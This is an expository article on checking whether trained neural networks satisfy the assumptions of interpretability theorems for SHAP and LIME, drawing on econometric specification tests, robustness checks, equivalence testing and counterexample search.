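# Testing the assumptions of interpretability theorems on real models

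## What does an interpretability theorem promise, and what does it assume?

Interpretability is the study of how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Some of this work is experimental, and some is mathematical. Interpretability theorems show that an explanation built in a certain way will be correct, will stay stable when the input changes a little, or will contain nothing superfluous. Each theorem guarantees its conclusion only if certain assumptions are true. Proving the theorem does not show that a trained network satisfies those assumptions, so that must be checked separately.

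A trained neural network is a function that takes an input $x$, such as an image or a loan applicant's details, and returns an output $f(x)$. A long list of numbers, the weights, determines which function it is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses how open such a system is to measurement. Researchers can record every weight and every activation (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output), so the difficulty in understanding a network comes from its complexity, not from hidden information. They can also query the network, which means changing the input, running the network again and comparing the outputs.

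An explanation is a simpler stand-in for this function, or for its behaviour around one input. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a chain in which the network approximates some phenomenon in the world and the explanation approximates the network. Interpretability theorems concern only the link between explanation and network, so an explanation of a bank's network can be correct even if the network has learned a foolish rule.

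### Explanations and their ingredients

Many of the theorems are about feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. If a model predicts a 0.6 chance that an applicant will repay, and the average prediction is 0.5, an attribution might give +0.2 to income, −0.1 to debt and 0 to age.

Occlusion is the most direct way to get such scores. It hides one part of the input and records how far the output moves. If the applicant's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when the debt figure is hidden, debt receives −0.1. Most networks cannot accept a missing value, so the hidden part has to be replaced, and the rule for replacing it is called the removal operator. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 explanation methods that rely on removal. Occlusion inserts zeros. Other methods insert default values, blur the image, extend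 the surrounding pixels into the gap or sample a replacement from a generative model, and a large group average the output over values from a dataset. The choice matters because a debt of zero describes an unusually solvent customer, not one whose debt the bank does not know.

A removal operator defines a value function $v(S)$, the model's score when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values. Two versions are common. The interventional version holds the features in $S$ fixed and averages over the other features as they occur in the whole population. The observational version averages only over cases that share the values in $S$. For an applicant with a high income, the interventional version averages over the debts of all customers, while the observational version averages over the debts of high earners. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that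 the two agree only when the features are statistically independent.

Shapley values turn a value function into attributions. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them a method for explaining predictions, SHAP. The recipe is to reveal the features one at a time, note how far each one moves the score when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. With $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

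$$\Phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

If income and debt are the only features, income's score is the average of its effect when added first and when added second. The scores always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates thousands of variants of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For the loan applicant, they might show that an income in the second quartile raises the score by 0.15. Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations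 was below 0.5.

A sufficient explanation is a set of features, without scores, whose values guarantee the prediction however the other features change. Income and debt are sufficient for a refusal if the model refuses every applicant with the same income and debt, whatever their age. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on activations instead of inputs. It is a second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction represents something recognisable. For example, one direction might be active only on passages in French.

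### Two recovery theorems

A theorem is a conditional: if the assumptions hold, so does the conclusion. The recovery theorem for SHAP is simple enough to state in full. It concerns generalized additive models, in which every feature contributes through a curve of its own and the contributions add up:

$$f(x)=c+g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d).$$

The curves can have any shape, but no feature may alter the effect of another. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that SHAP recovers the curves of such a model on either of two conditions: the value function is interventional, or it is observational and the features are independent. In symbols, $\Phi_i(x)=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$. The score of a feature is the height of its curve at this input, measured from the curve's average height. (The full theorem also covers models with interactions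 among up to $n$ features, for a matching extension of SHAP.)

The interventional case takes only a few lines to prove. A kept feature $j$ contributes $g_j(x_j)$ to $v(S)$, and a hidden one contributes its average, $\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$. Revealing feature $i$ therefore changes $v(S)$ by $g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, whichever features were revealed before it. The Shapley formula averages these identical changes, so the feature's score is the same amount. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the score is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, a case that Lundberg and Lee had already given. (Their corollary gives the base value as the model's intercept, but it has to be the average prediction for the scores to add up to the prediction.) Bordt and von Luxburg also tested the result by training an additive model on census data and running the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. They found that the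 values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that feature.

In the observational case, the independence assumption affects the scores. An example is $f=x_1+x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ shifts the expected value of $x_2$ to $\rho x_1$, so revealing $x_1$ first changes the expected output by $(1+\rho)x_1$. Bordt and von Luxburg average over the two orders of revealing the features and obtain $\Phi_1=(1+\rho/2)\,x_1-(\rho/2)\,x_2$. With $\rho=0.8$ and the input $(1,0)$, the scores are 1.4 for $x_1$ and −0.4 for $x_2$, although $x_2$ adds nothing to the output.

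The corresponding result for LIME, in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), assumes that the model $f$ is linear with coefficients $a_j$ and that LIME draws its variants of the input from a normal distribution. Given enough variants, LIME's coefficient for feature $j$ is then close to $a_j$ times a factor that depends on LIME's settings and on where the input lies, so LIME does not generally recover $a_j$ itself. For $f=10x_1-10x_2$, the theory gives about 11.4 and −4.1, and zero for every feature that the model ignores. The factor also depends on the bandwidth, the setting that determines how close a variant must be to the input to count. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, $x_2$ dropped out of the explanation. Their formula implies that a slightly smaller bandwidth would give $x_2$ the wrong sign, because the factor passes through zero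 there.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) again finds that explanations are proportional to the coefficients of a linear model. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds a simpler relationship for text, where every word's score at the default settings is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its value in the document.

### Models outside the class

Neither theorem applies to a model that is not additive, or not linear. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean zero. SHAP splits the product evenly, so at the input $(1,1)$ each feature scores 0.5. The additive model $(x_1+x_2)/2$ has the same output and scores there, but at $(1,-1)$ the product model outputs −1 and the additive model outputs 0. Someone who sees only the prediction and the SHAP values at $(1,1)$ cannot tell which model produced them.

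Bordt and von Luxburg derived the general rule that a feature's SHAP value is its own term, plus half of every pairwise interaction it takes part in, plus a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel, so a feature that the model uses heavily can have a SHAP value of zero.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) make the point more generally in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all fit a linear model to the network over some neighbourhood of the input. If the network is itself linear, the fit can be perfect everywhere, which they call model recovery. Otherwise, there is a positive distance between the network and the nearest linear model. They prove that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that distance.

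A related question is how much an explanation allows its reader to rule out. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the range of predictions that the model could be making on other inputs, beyond what the prediction itself already implies. SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and informative when the depth of the tree has a limit. Additivity alone is no rescue. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be trees of unlimited depth. The recovery theorem still holds for those models, but the height of a curve at one input does not constrain its height at the next. (Negative theorems like these have assumptions too.)

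### Three kinds of assumption

The assumptions differ in what we have to examine to check them. Some are about the model, which must be linear, additive, smooth or monotone (roughly, restoring hidden features never lowers the score). We can test these by querying the model, but the property must hold on every input the theorem uses, not only on realistic ones. Interventional SHAP, for example, evaluates the model on inputs that mix features from different customers, such as a student's income with a property developer's debts. A network that is additive on real customers but not on these mixtures violates the additivity assumption.

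Other assumptions are about the data and the removal operator, such as that the features are independent or that masked inputs resemble real ones. Günther and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two features are always equal, so all the data lie on a diagonal. A developer could change the model's SHAP values by altering the model away from the diagonal, without changing any prediction on real data.

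Finally, a theorem may assume that the explainer drew enough samples, that its optimisation converged, or that the problem it solves has only one solution. Bordt and von Luxburg examined sampling with a checkerboard function, which consists of a single interaction among $k$ features. With too few samples, their estimates contained lower-order effects that do not exist. For $k=3$, these effects disappeared as the number of samples increased. For $k=7$, up to a million samples were enough to detect the interaction but not to measure it precisely. Uniqueness can also fail. A function with interactions has many decompositions into additive terms, and two training runs of a sparse autoencoder may produce different dictionaries.

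Some of the conditions in a theorem's "if" part are definitions. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These are requirements on the explanation, so no measurement on a network could refute them, though one can argue about whether they are the right requirements. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the scores match what the network computes.

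Other conditions only shorten a proof or a computation. Garreau and von Luxburg leave out LIME's usual penalty on large coefficients and use theoretical quantiles instead of measured ones, but they expect their main findings to hold without either simplification. They think even the assumption of linearity could be replaced by a limit on the model's curvature near the input, as long as the bandwidth is not too large.

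A condition is necessary if the conclusion no longer follows without it, which can't be determined from the condition's wording alone. "The features are independent" is an optional simplification in the algorithms of Lundberg and Lee, a necessary assumption in the observational theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg, and absent from their interventional one. In the correlated sum above, additivity still holds but independence does not, and recovery fails.

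### When an assumption fails

If a network violates one of a theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer supports its conclusion for that network, but the conclusion may still be true. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel ridge regressor, a nonlinear model, on Boston house prices, and LIME's coefficients roughly agreed with the formula for linear models. In the correlated sum, observational SHAP misstates the contribution of $x_1$ by $(\rho/2)(x_1-x_2)$, so it is wrong at almost every input but exactly right wherever $x_1=x_2$. Showing that a conclusion is false requires separate evidence, such as a comparison with a model whose workings the tester already knows.

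Failures also differ in frequency and size. One counterexample refutes an assumption about all inputs, but a bank that explains ordinary loan decisions may not be concerned about a failure on one odd input in a million. To learn how often the assumption fails, the bank would need to test it on a sample of the applications it receives.

The correlated sum shows most clearly why the size of a violation matters. At $\rho=0.02$ the features are dependent, and a specification test, which economists use to check a model's assumptions against data, would probably detect this with a few tens of thousands of observations. Yet the error in the score of $x_1$ is only a hundredth of the gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$. At $\rho=0.8$ the error is four tenths of the gap. The test rejects independence in both cases, but the explanation would mislead an applicant only in the second.

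Departures from additivity also vary in size. Bordt and von Luxburg compute the average number of features per term in a model's decomposition, weighting each term by its magnitude, so that a model without interactions scores no higher than 1. This measure differed widely among boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers across four datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had very strong interactions but still tended to predict less accurately than the additive model. A model described as "not additive" can therefore have only a weak interaction between two features or almost no additive part, and SHAP values alone are not enough to tell which.

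## How do economists test the assumptions behind their estimates?

Economists face the same difficulty as anyone who uses an interpretability theorem. Their methods provably recover an effect, but only under assumptions that the data may violate. Their tools for dealing with this include specification tests and robustness checks. In a robustness check, the economist repeats the estimate under different analysis choices and sees whether the answer changes.

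Suppose an economist wants to know how much a training course raises hourly pay. The usual method is linear regression, which fits a straight line, pay $=a+b\times$ training, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. The slope $b$ is the estimated effect, and its standard error measures how much the slope typically varies from one sample of workers to another. On average, the slope equals the true effect if everything else that influences pay is unrelated to who takes the course. This assumption fails if, for example, job centres send people to the course who would have earned little anyway. Checking whether the line's errors are correlated with training won't reveal the problem, because a least-squares fit makes that correlation zero whether or not the assumption is true.

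### Comparing two estimates

In *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, Hausman (1976, published in *Econometrica* in 1978) proposed testing an assumption by comparing two estimators, or recipes for computing the effect from data. One is efficient, meaning that no other unbiased recipe varies less from sample to sample if the assumption is true. The other is less precise but robust, meaning that it is right on average whether or not the assumption is true. If the assumption is true, the two estimates differ only by chance, but if it is false, the efficient estimator converges on a wrong number and the estimates differ by more than chance.

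In the training example, least squares is the efficient estimator. Suppose a lottery decided who was offered a place, and not everyone accepted. A robust estimator can then use only the variation in training that the lottery caused, which is unrelated to the workers' prospects. Economists call the lottery an instrument. The resulting estimate is less precise because it ignores the rest of the variation.

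Let $b_0$ be the efficient estimate, $b_1$ the robust one and $q=b_1-b_0$ the gap. To judge whether the gap is too large to be chance, we need its variance. That looks awkward, since both estimates come from the same data and so are correlated. Hausman proved that if the assumption is true, $b_0$ and $q$ are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that their covariance $C$ were not zero. For any number $r$, the combination $b_0+rq$ would also be unbiased, with variance

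$$V(b_0)+2rC+r^2V(q).$$

If $r$ is small and has the opposite sign to $C$, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the combination varies less than $b_0$. But $b_0$ is efficient, so nothing unbiased can vary less, and $C$ must be zero. Since $b_1=b_0+q$, it follows that $V(b_1)=V(b_0)+V(q)$. The variance of the gap is therefore just the difference between the two variances, and the test statistic is

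$$m=\frac{(b_1-b_0)^2}{V(b_1)-V(b_0)}.$$

When the assumption is true and the sample is large, $m$ exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the critical value for a test at the 5% level.

Suppose the efficient estimate is 0.50 dollars an hour, with a standard error of 0.03, and the robust estimate is 0.62, with a standard error of 0.05. The squared gap is $0.12^2=0.0144$. The variance of the gap is $0.05^2-0.03^2=0.0016$, so $m=0.0144/0.0016=9.0$ and the economist rejects the assumption. Someone who treated the two estimates as independent would have added the variances, got 4.2, and thought the evidence much weaker than it is.

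The test's power, the probability that it detects a real violation, depends on how large the bias is compared with the standard error of the gap. Here that standard error is 0.04, so the test would detect a bias of 0.12 about 85% of the time. It would detect a bias of 0.04 only about 17% of the time, even though that bias is larger than the efficient estimate's standard error.

Hausman's main example used six years of data on 629 male high school graduates. Workers differ in ways that no survey records, such as "spunk". A random-effects model assumes these differences are unrelated to the other variables in the wage equation, and it is efficient if that is true. A fixed-effects model gives each worker a separate constant, so it works even if spunk is correlated with, say, steady employment. The random-effects estimate was that being unemployed the year before lowered wages by 2.8%, while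 the fixed-effects estimate was 0.4%. The test statistic for all ten coefficients was 12.99, well above the 1% critical value of 2.32, so the test rejected the random-effects assumption. The result also cast doubt on earlier wage studies that used a single year of data, because they had to make the same assumption.

A second example shows that passing a test can be weak evidence for a model. Hausman tested Klein Model I, a small model of the American economy between the wars, and obtained a test statistic of 12.71, where chance alone would give 12 on average. But earlier tests had rejected some of the model's restrictions. Hausman attributed the pass to low power, because the standard errors were too large to distinguish misspecification from chance.

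The test itself assumes that the robust estimator really is robust, and its variance formula assumes that the other estimator is efficient. Least squares is inefficient when the errors vary more for some workers than for others. In that case, one option in *The Hausman Test, and Some Alternatives, with Heteroskedastic Data* (2012) is to directly estimate the variance of the gap between the two estimates.

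### Adding terms that should not matter

A regression can also give wrong estimates because the true relationship is not a straight line. Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, developed four tests for specification errors, including omitted variables and incorrect functional form. The best known is RESET, the regression specification error test. In its usual form, the economist fits the regression, computes the fitted values $\hat y$, and refits it with $\hat y^2$ and $\hat y^3$ as extra variables. If the original form was right, the extra terms improve the fit only by chance. *Some Specification Tests* (1992) explains that powers of the variables may approximate the correct form when the original is wrong, so a larger improvement is evidence of misspecification.

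The lecture slides *Regression Specification Error Test (RESET test)* (2014) apply the test to a textbook example on house prices. A regression of price on lot size, floor area and number of bedrooms gives a test statistic of 4.67, above the critical value of 3.11. When prices and areas are in logarithms, the statistic falls to 2.57 and the model passes, but narrowly, because a correct model would produce a value that high only about 8% of the time.

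RESET can miss interactions between features, which violate additivity. Take $y=x_1+x_2x_3$, where the three features are independent with mean zero. A linear regression gives $x_1$ a coefficient of about 1 and the other two coefficients near zero, so the fitted value is approximately $x_1$. Its powers are unrelated to the product $x_2x_3$, so the model passes RESET about as often as a correct one would. The test would therefore miss the kind of interaction that breaks the recovery theorem for SHAP. To find it, the economist would have to suspect it and add $x_2x_3$ to the regression.

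Few economists run such tests. The blog post *tests for rest of us* (2020) criticizes empirical researchers for overlooking them, and expresses hope that they do so out of ignorance rather than fear of the results.

### Spare instruments and placebos

One instrument is enough to estimate one effect. With a second, the economist can test an extra restriction, because each instrument gives its own estimate and the two should agree. Denis Sargan devised a test of this in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen generalised it in 1982. The economist estimates the effect using both instruments together, then regresses the remaining errors on the instruments. If both instruments are valid, they should explain almost none of the errors. The test statistic is the sample size times the share of variance explained, and with one extra instrument its critical value is again 3.84.

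The formula for a single instrument shows what the test can miss. In a large sample, the estimate from an instrument $z$ approaches

$$b+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,u)}{\operatorname{cov}(z,x)},$$

where $x$ is training and $u$ is everything else that affects pay. A valid instrument is unrelated to $u$, so the second term vanishes. But two invalid instruments also agree if their second terms happen to be equal. Suppose the instruments are living near a training centre and living on a bus route to it. Both are more common in cities, where pay is higher for other reasons. If the true effect is 0.40 and city living adds 0.22 to each estimate, both instruments give 0.62 and the test has no power to detect the error, however many workers the economist surveys. *Complementary Evidence and Triangulation* makes the same point about whole research designs: if two designs share a false assumption, their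 agreement is hardly evidence that either is valid.

A placebo test applies the method where the true effect must be zero. For example, this year's training course cannot have raised last year's pay, so if a regression of last year's pay on this year's training finds an effect, the method is picking up differences between the people who enrolled and those who did not. *Robustness Checks*, a textbook chapter, notes that the right placebo depends on the method. A placebo test can detect only violations that are also present in the placebo setting. A test on last year's pay would miss the bias that arises if the trainees' main employer closed in the week the course began.

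Placebo tests are routine in difference-in-differences studies. Suppose one town offers the course and a neighbouring town does not. If average pay rises by 1.50 dollars in the first town and by 1.00 in the second, the estimated effect is 0.50. This is right if pay in the two towns would have risen equally without the course, an assumption known as parallel trends. Economists can't observe how pay in the first town would have changed without the course, so they check whether pay rose equally in both towns in the years before it, a placebo test called a pre-trend test.

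### Fragile conclusions

Specification tests check one assumption at a time. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, worried more about how many assumptions there are and how freely economists can choose among them. Economists fit many models, perhaps thousands, and publish the ones they like, so the standard errors no longer have their textbook interpretation.

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty due to sampling but not the uncertainty due to wrong assumptions. Leamer illustrates this with a roomful of volunteers who measure a coin with rulers and arrive at 1.325 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.013. Three more roomfuls would halve the standard error but would not overcome the limits of the rulers, so it would make more sense to buy a micrometer.

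Leamer calls an inference fragile if minor changes in the assumptions can reverse it. He argues that researchers should therefore report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Extreme bounds analysis is one way to do this. The researcher sorts the variables into important ones, which stay in every regression, and doubtful ones, which may be left out or combined in any linear way. The bounds are the lowest and highest estimates these regressions can produce.

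As an example, Leamer examined whether executions deter murder, using 1950 data from 44 American states. With every variable included, each execution is associated with 13.22 fewer murders (standard error 7.2). Leamer then computed the bounds for five imaginary researchers with different ideas about why people kill.

| Researcher's outlook | Variables always kept | Lowest estimate (murders per execution) | Highest estimate |
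|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 | 4.10 |

The first two researchers would find that executions deter murder no matter how they treated the doubtful variables. Each of the other three could find either that executions deter murder or that they cause it, depending on how they treated those variables. Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to believe.

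McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, replied that the bounds contain no new information because they are a function of the standard test statistic for dropping the doubtful variables. They also thought the method was as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The table tends to support the second objection, since the verdict depends on which variables a researcher calls doubtful.

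Specification curves are a more recent way to report the mapping. The researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and plots the estimates in order of size, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. Three measures of pay, four sets of control variables and two treatments of outliers make 24 regressions. *The Philosophy of Robustness* describes a robust finding as one that persists across plausible specifications, even if the estimates are not identical. But the 24 results are not independent evidence, because they all use the same workers. If none of the control variables measures motivation, all 24 may be wrong in the same direction.

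### When a stable coefficient is evidence

In the most common robustness check, an economist adds control variables to the regression and is reassured if the coefficient of interest hardly changes. Lu and White (2014), in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, showed that this stability, as economists usually check it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the coefficient to measure the causal effect. Chen and Pearl (2015), in *Exogeneity and Robustness*, worked out which added variables make the check informative.

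Adding a variable to a regression of pay on training leaves the slope unchanged in two situations. Either the variable is unrelated to training, or it is unrelated to pay among people with the same training. In the first situation, checking whether the slope changes cannot reveal that it is biased. For example, adding the day of the month on which a worker was born would not change even a badly biased slope, because that day is unrelated to training. Chen and Pearl argue that Lu and White's own advice on choosing variables has this defect, because it selects variables that are independent of the cause once the original controls are included.

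False alarms are also possible. People with higher pay tend to rent more expensive homes, so rent is partly a consequence of pay. Suppose rent equals pay plus random noise, and the noise has the same variance as the part of pay that training does not explain. Adding rent to the regression then halves the slope on training, even if the original slope was correct.

A check is useful only if the economist's theory implies that the slope is right both with and without the added variable, and the slope can move if the theory is wrong. The lottery for places on the course meets both conditions. Suppose that the lottery, an unmeasured trait and other random factors contribute equally and independently to how much training people take, and that the trait also affects pay directly. The slope is then off by a third of the trait's effect on pay when the lottery is left out of the regression, and by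 half when it is included. The slope would not move if the trait had no effect on pay, so the shift exposes a confounder that nobody has measured. Chen and Pearl show that this check and a Hausman test with the lottery as its instrument examine the same restriction on the data.

Economists seldom say how far a coefficient may move before it counts as unstable. In *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, Prallon (2026) found that 52 of the 56 articles in one applied journal in 2023 reported robustness results, and observed that researchers often just call such results "qualitatively similar". Lu and White offer a Hausman-type test of whether the coefficients are exactly equal. Prallon thinks this test is too strict, since a slightly flawed regression can still be informative, and proposes a "robustness radius", which is the smallest distance $b$ for which the data do not reject the claim that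 every check lies within $b$ of the main result.

For the two estimates of 0.50 and 0.62, whose difference has a standard error of 0.04, the radius is about 0.05. If the standard error were 0.10, the radius would be zero. The radius is a lower limit on the true distance, so a small one can mean either that the checks agree closely or that they are noisy.

### What happens after a pass

The ordinary specification test has the same weakness. Its null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it, is that the assumption holds exactly. A small or noisy sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. But with a large enough sample, a general test of fit will reject any assumption, since none is exactly true. Leamer dismissed such tests as elaborate rituals for measuring the sample size.

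In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) measured how much this matters for pre-trend tests. Roth found 70 articles in three leading economics journals that plotted trends before a policy, and had usable data for 12 of them. None of the 12 discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out. Roth simulated data with each article's precision and gave only the treated group a steady trend, just steep enough for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The resulting bias was often comparable to the article's reported effect, and sometimes larger. With a trend that the test would detect half the time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time in the worst case.

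Suppose, in the example of the two towns, that the course does nothing, but pay in the first town has always grown slightly faster. Compared with the year before the course, the pay gap between the towns differs by the same amount one year earlier and one year later, but with opposite signs. If both differences are estimated equally precisely, the pre-trend test is exactly as likely to detect the earlier one as the economist is to mistake the later one for an effect of the course. So if the test detects the trend half the time, the economist will also find a false effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

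Looking only at studies that pass can make the bias worse. Both gaps are measured from the same base year. If chance makes pay in the first town unusually low in that year, the earlier gap shrinks towards zero and the test passes, but the later gap grows. With equal and independent noise in each year, and a trend that the test catches half the time, passing raises the average bias by about a fifth. Roth found that selection added to the bias on the average effect in ten of the 12 studies. For the first period after treatment, it could roughly double the bias. (These results are for straight-line trends, and journals may favour studies whose tests had little power.)

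The simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) are slightly more favorable to the pretest. In one setting with no true effect, researchers who did not screen for pre-trends would report an effect 71.7% of the time. Among samples that passed the screen, the rate fell to 24.9%, still about five times the nominal rate. So a pretest can remove many of the worst samples and still leave a set in which the usual error rates are wrong.

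Economists have known for decades that the classical guarantees fail when the same data are used both to choose an estimator and to draw conclusions. Hausman warned of this problem and advised researchers choosing between two estimators to publish both estimates. A better-designed test can sometimes avoid the problem. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) gives a pre-trend test that uses only untreated observations and does not distort later inference, provided that the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

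### Making the violation the null hypothesis

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the violation is at least as large as some margin. The researcher may call the assumption approximately true only if the data reject this hypothesis. A simple version tests at the 5% level by checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the violation lies entirely inside the margin.

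One example is the assumption that two features are independent. In the correlated sum $x_1+x_2$, the error in the score of $x_1$ is $\rho/2$ times the gap between the features, so someone who can tolerate an error of a fortieth of the gap would set the margin at $\rho=0.05$. If a sample of 100 customers gives a correlation of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.10, an ordinary test does not reject independence. But the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.18, so the sample does not show that the correlation is within the margin. With 40,000 customers and the same estimate, the standard error is 0.005. The ordinary test now rejects independence, even though the interval, from 0.012 to 0.028, is well inside the margin. As the sample grows, an assumption that is nearly true becomes more likely to fail the ordinary test and more likely to pass the equivalence test.

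The conclusion then depends on the margin, which can't be determined by statistics. In this example, it follows from how much error the user will accept. In most economic applications, the link between violating the assumption and the resulting error is less direct. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can also pass almost any test.

Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, built such tests for parallel trends and applied them to a well-known 2004 study of police presence and car theft in Buenos Aires. They concluded that the reported effects might be due to differences in trend too small for the traditional pretest to detect.

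Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, also set an acceptable level of violation in advance. If the estimated violation is below that level, the researcher assumes that it gets no worse after the policy begins, and widens the confidence interval to cover the largest bias possible under that assumption. The intervals remain valid in large samples even though only studies that pass the test report them. In data on a reform of local government in Vietnam, two outcomes passed, and their wider intervals included zero. The third, the number of communes with agricultural centres, failed because the trends before the reform differed too much, so Mikhaeil and Harshaw reported no estimate for it.

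That assumption about what happens after the policy begins remains untested. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that even exactly parallel trends before a policy do not guarantee parallel trends afterwards. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) makes the same objection to Dette and Schumann's tests, saying that they solve the problem of power but do not examine the years in which the assumption has to hold.

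## How can an assumption be refuted on a trained network?

Someone who studies a trained network can test a counterfactual by querying it, for example on a loan application with the income kept and the debt hidden, whereas an economist cannot rerun a worker's career without the training course. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat questions about a model's behaviour as hypothesis tests and note that the usual randomness is absent. Training is over, so the function under study does not vary from one sample of data to the next.

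Most assumptions about models are universal claims, such as that restoring a hidden feature never lowers the score. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, without a standard error or a significance level. The violation only has to be larger than the computer's rounding error and occur on an input that the theorem covers. Chance enters through the choice of which inputs and masks to try, where a mask specifies which features to keep and which to hide. Assumptions about the data, such as independence between features, remain statistical, and the economists' tests still apply to them.

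### Sampling, search and proof

Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, compared ways of finding counterexamples to the rule that raising one feature while the others stay fixed must never lower the prediction. This rule is about a feature's value, but the same methods work for rules about restoring hidden features. In their example, a bank has records of five customers, all consistent with the rule that a longer contract never means a smaller loan. A decision tree fitted to the records predicts all five correctly. But the tree violates the rule for a childless customer with an income of 30,000 dollars, predicting a high loan if the contract length is 9 and a medium loan if it is 10.

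Random sampling is one way to find such pairs. Its advantage is that the share of sampled pairs that break the rule estimates how often the rule fails. Adaptive random testing, a variant, draws several candidate pairs at each step and keeps the one farthest from those already tried. This covers the space more evenly but no longer gives a simple estimate of the failure rate.

Adversarial search deliberately looks for counterexamples to an assumption. Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate the unknown model, translate the tree into a logical formula, and use a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a formula) to find a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. They then try the pair on the model itself. If the model breaks the rule too, the pair is a counterexample. Otherwise they add the model's outputs to the tree's training data, refit the tree and search again. In an evaluation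 on 90 models, this method found failures more effectively and efficiently than either adaptive random testing or property-based testing, a general technique that checks a stated rule on generated inputs.

The failures that a search finds can show how bad the worst cases are, but not how common failures are, because the search concentrates on places where they are likely. A search that finds no failures may just have been too weak.

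Only formal verification can prove that no counterexample exists. If the solver finds that no pair breaks the rule for the tree, the tree is monotone, but the model it imitates may still not be. A proof for the model has to take account of everything the model computes, which is often infeasible. Jha and Raskhodnikova (2011), in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*, point out that it is NP-hard to decide whether a circuit's Lipschitz constant is below a given number, so no known method is fast in every case. (Researchers can sometimes certify looser bounds instead, even for language models.)

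For a single input with few features, the tester can check every mask. Twenty features give 1,048,576 masks and about 10.5 million pairs of masks that differ in one feature. A computer can run a small model on every mask and compare the scores in each pair, which settles whether restoring a feature ever lowers the score for that input. Forty features give about a trillion masks, so the tester has to go back to sampling or searching.

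### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a rule fails in a share $p$ of all cases. A sample of $n$ independent cases contains no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After $n$ clean checks, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication in a new procedure. They give it for samples of more than 30.

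300 clean checks are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. No number of clean checks brings the upper limit on the failure rate to zero, so sampling can support the claim that failures are rare but can never establish a universal assumption. In the economists' terms, 300 clean checks pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1%. If 12 of the 300 checks fail instead, the universal claim is false, and the estimated failure rate is 4%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

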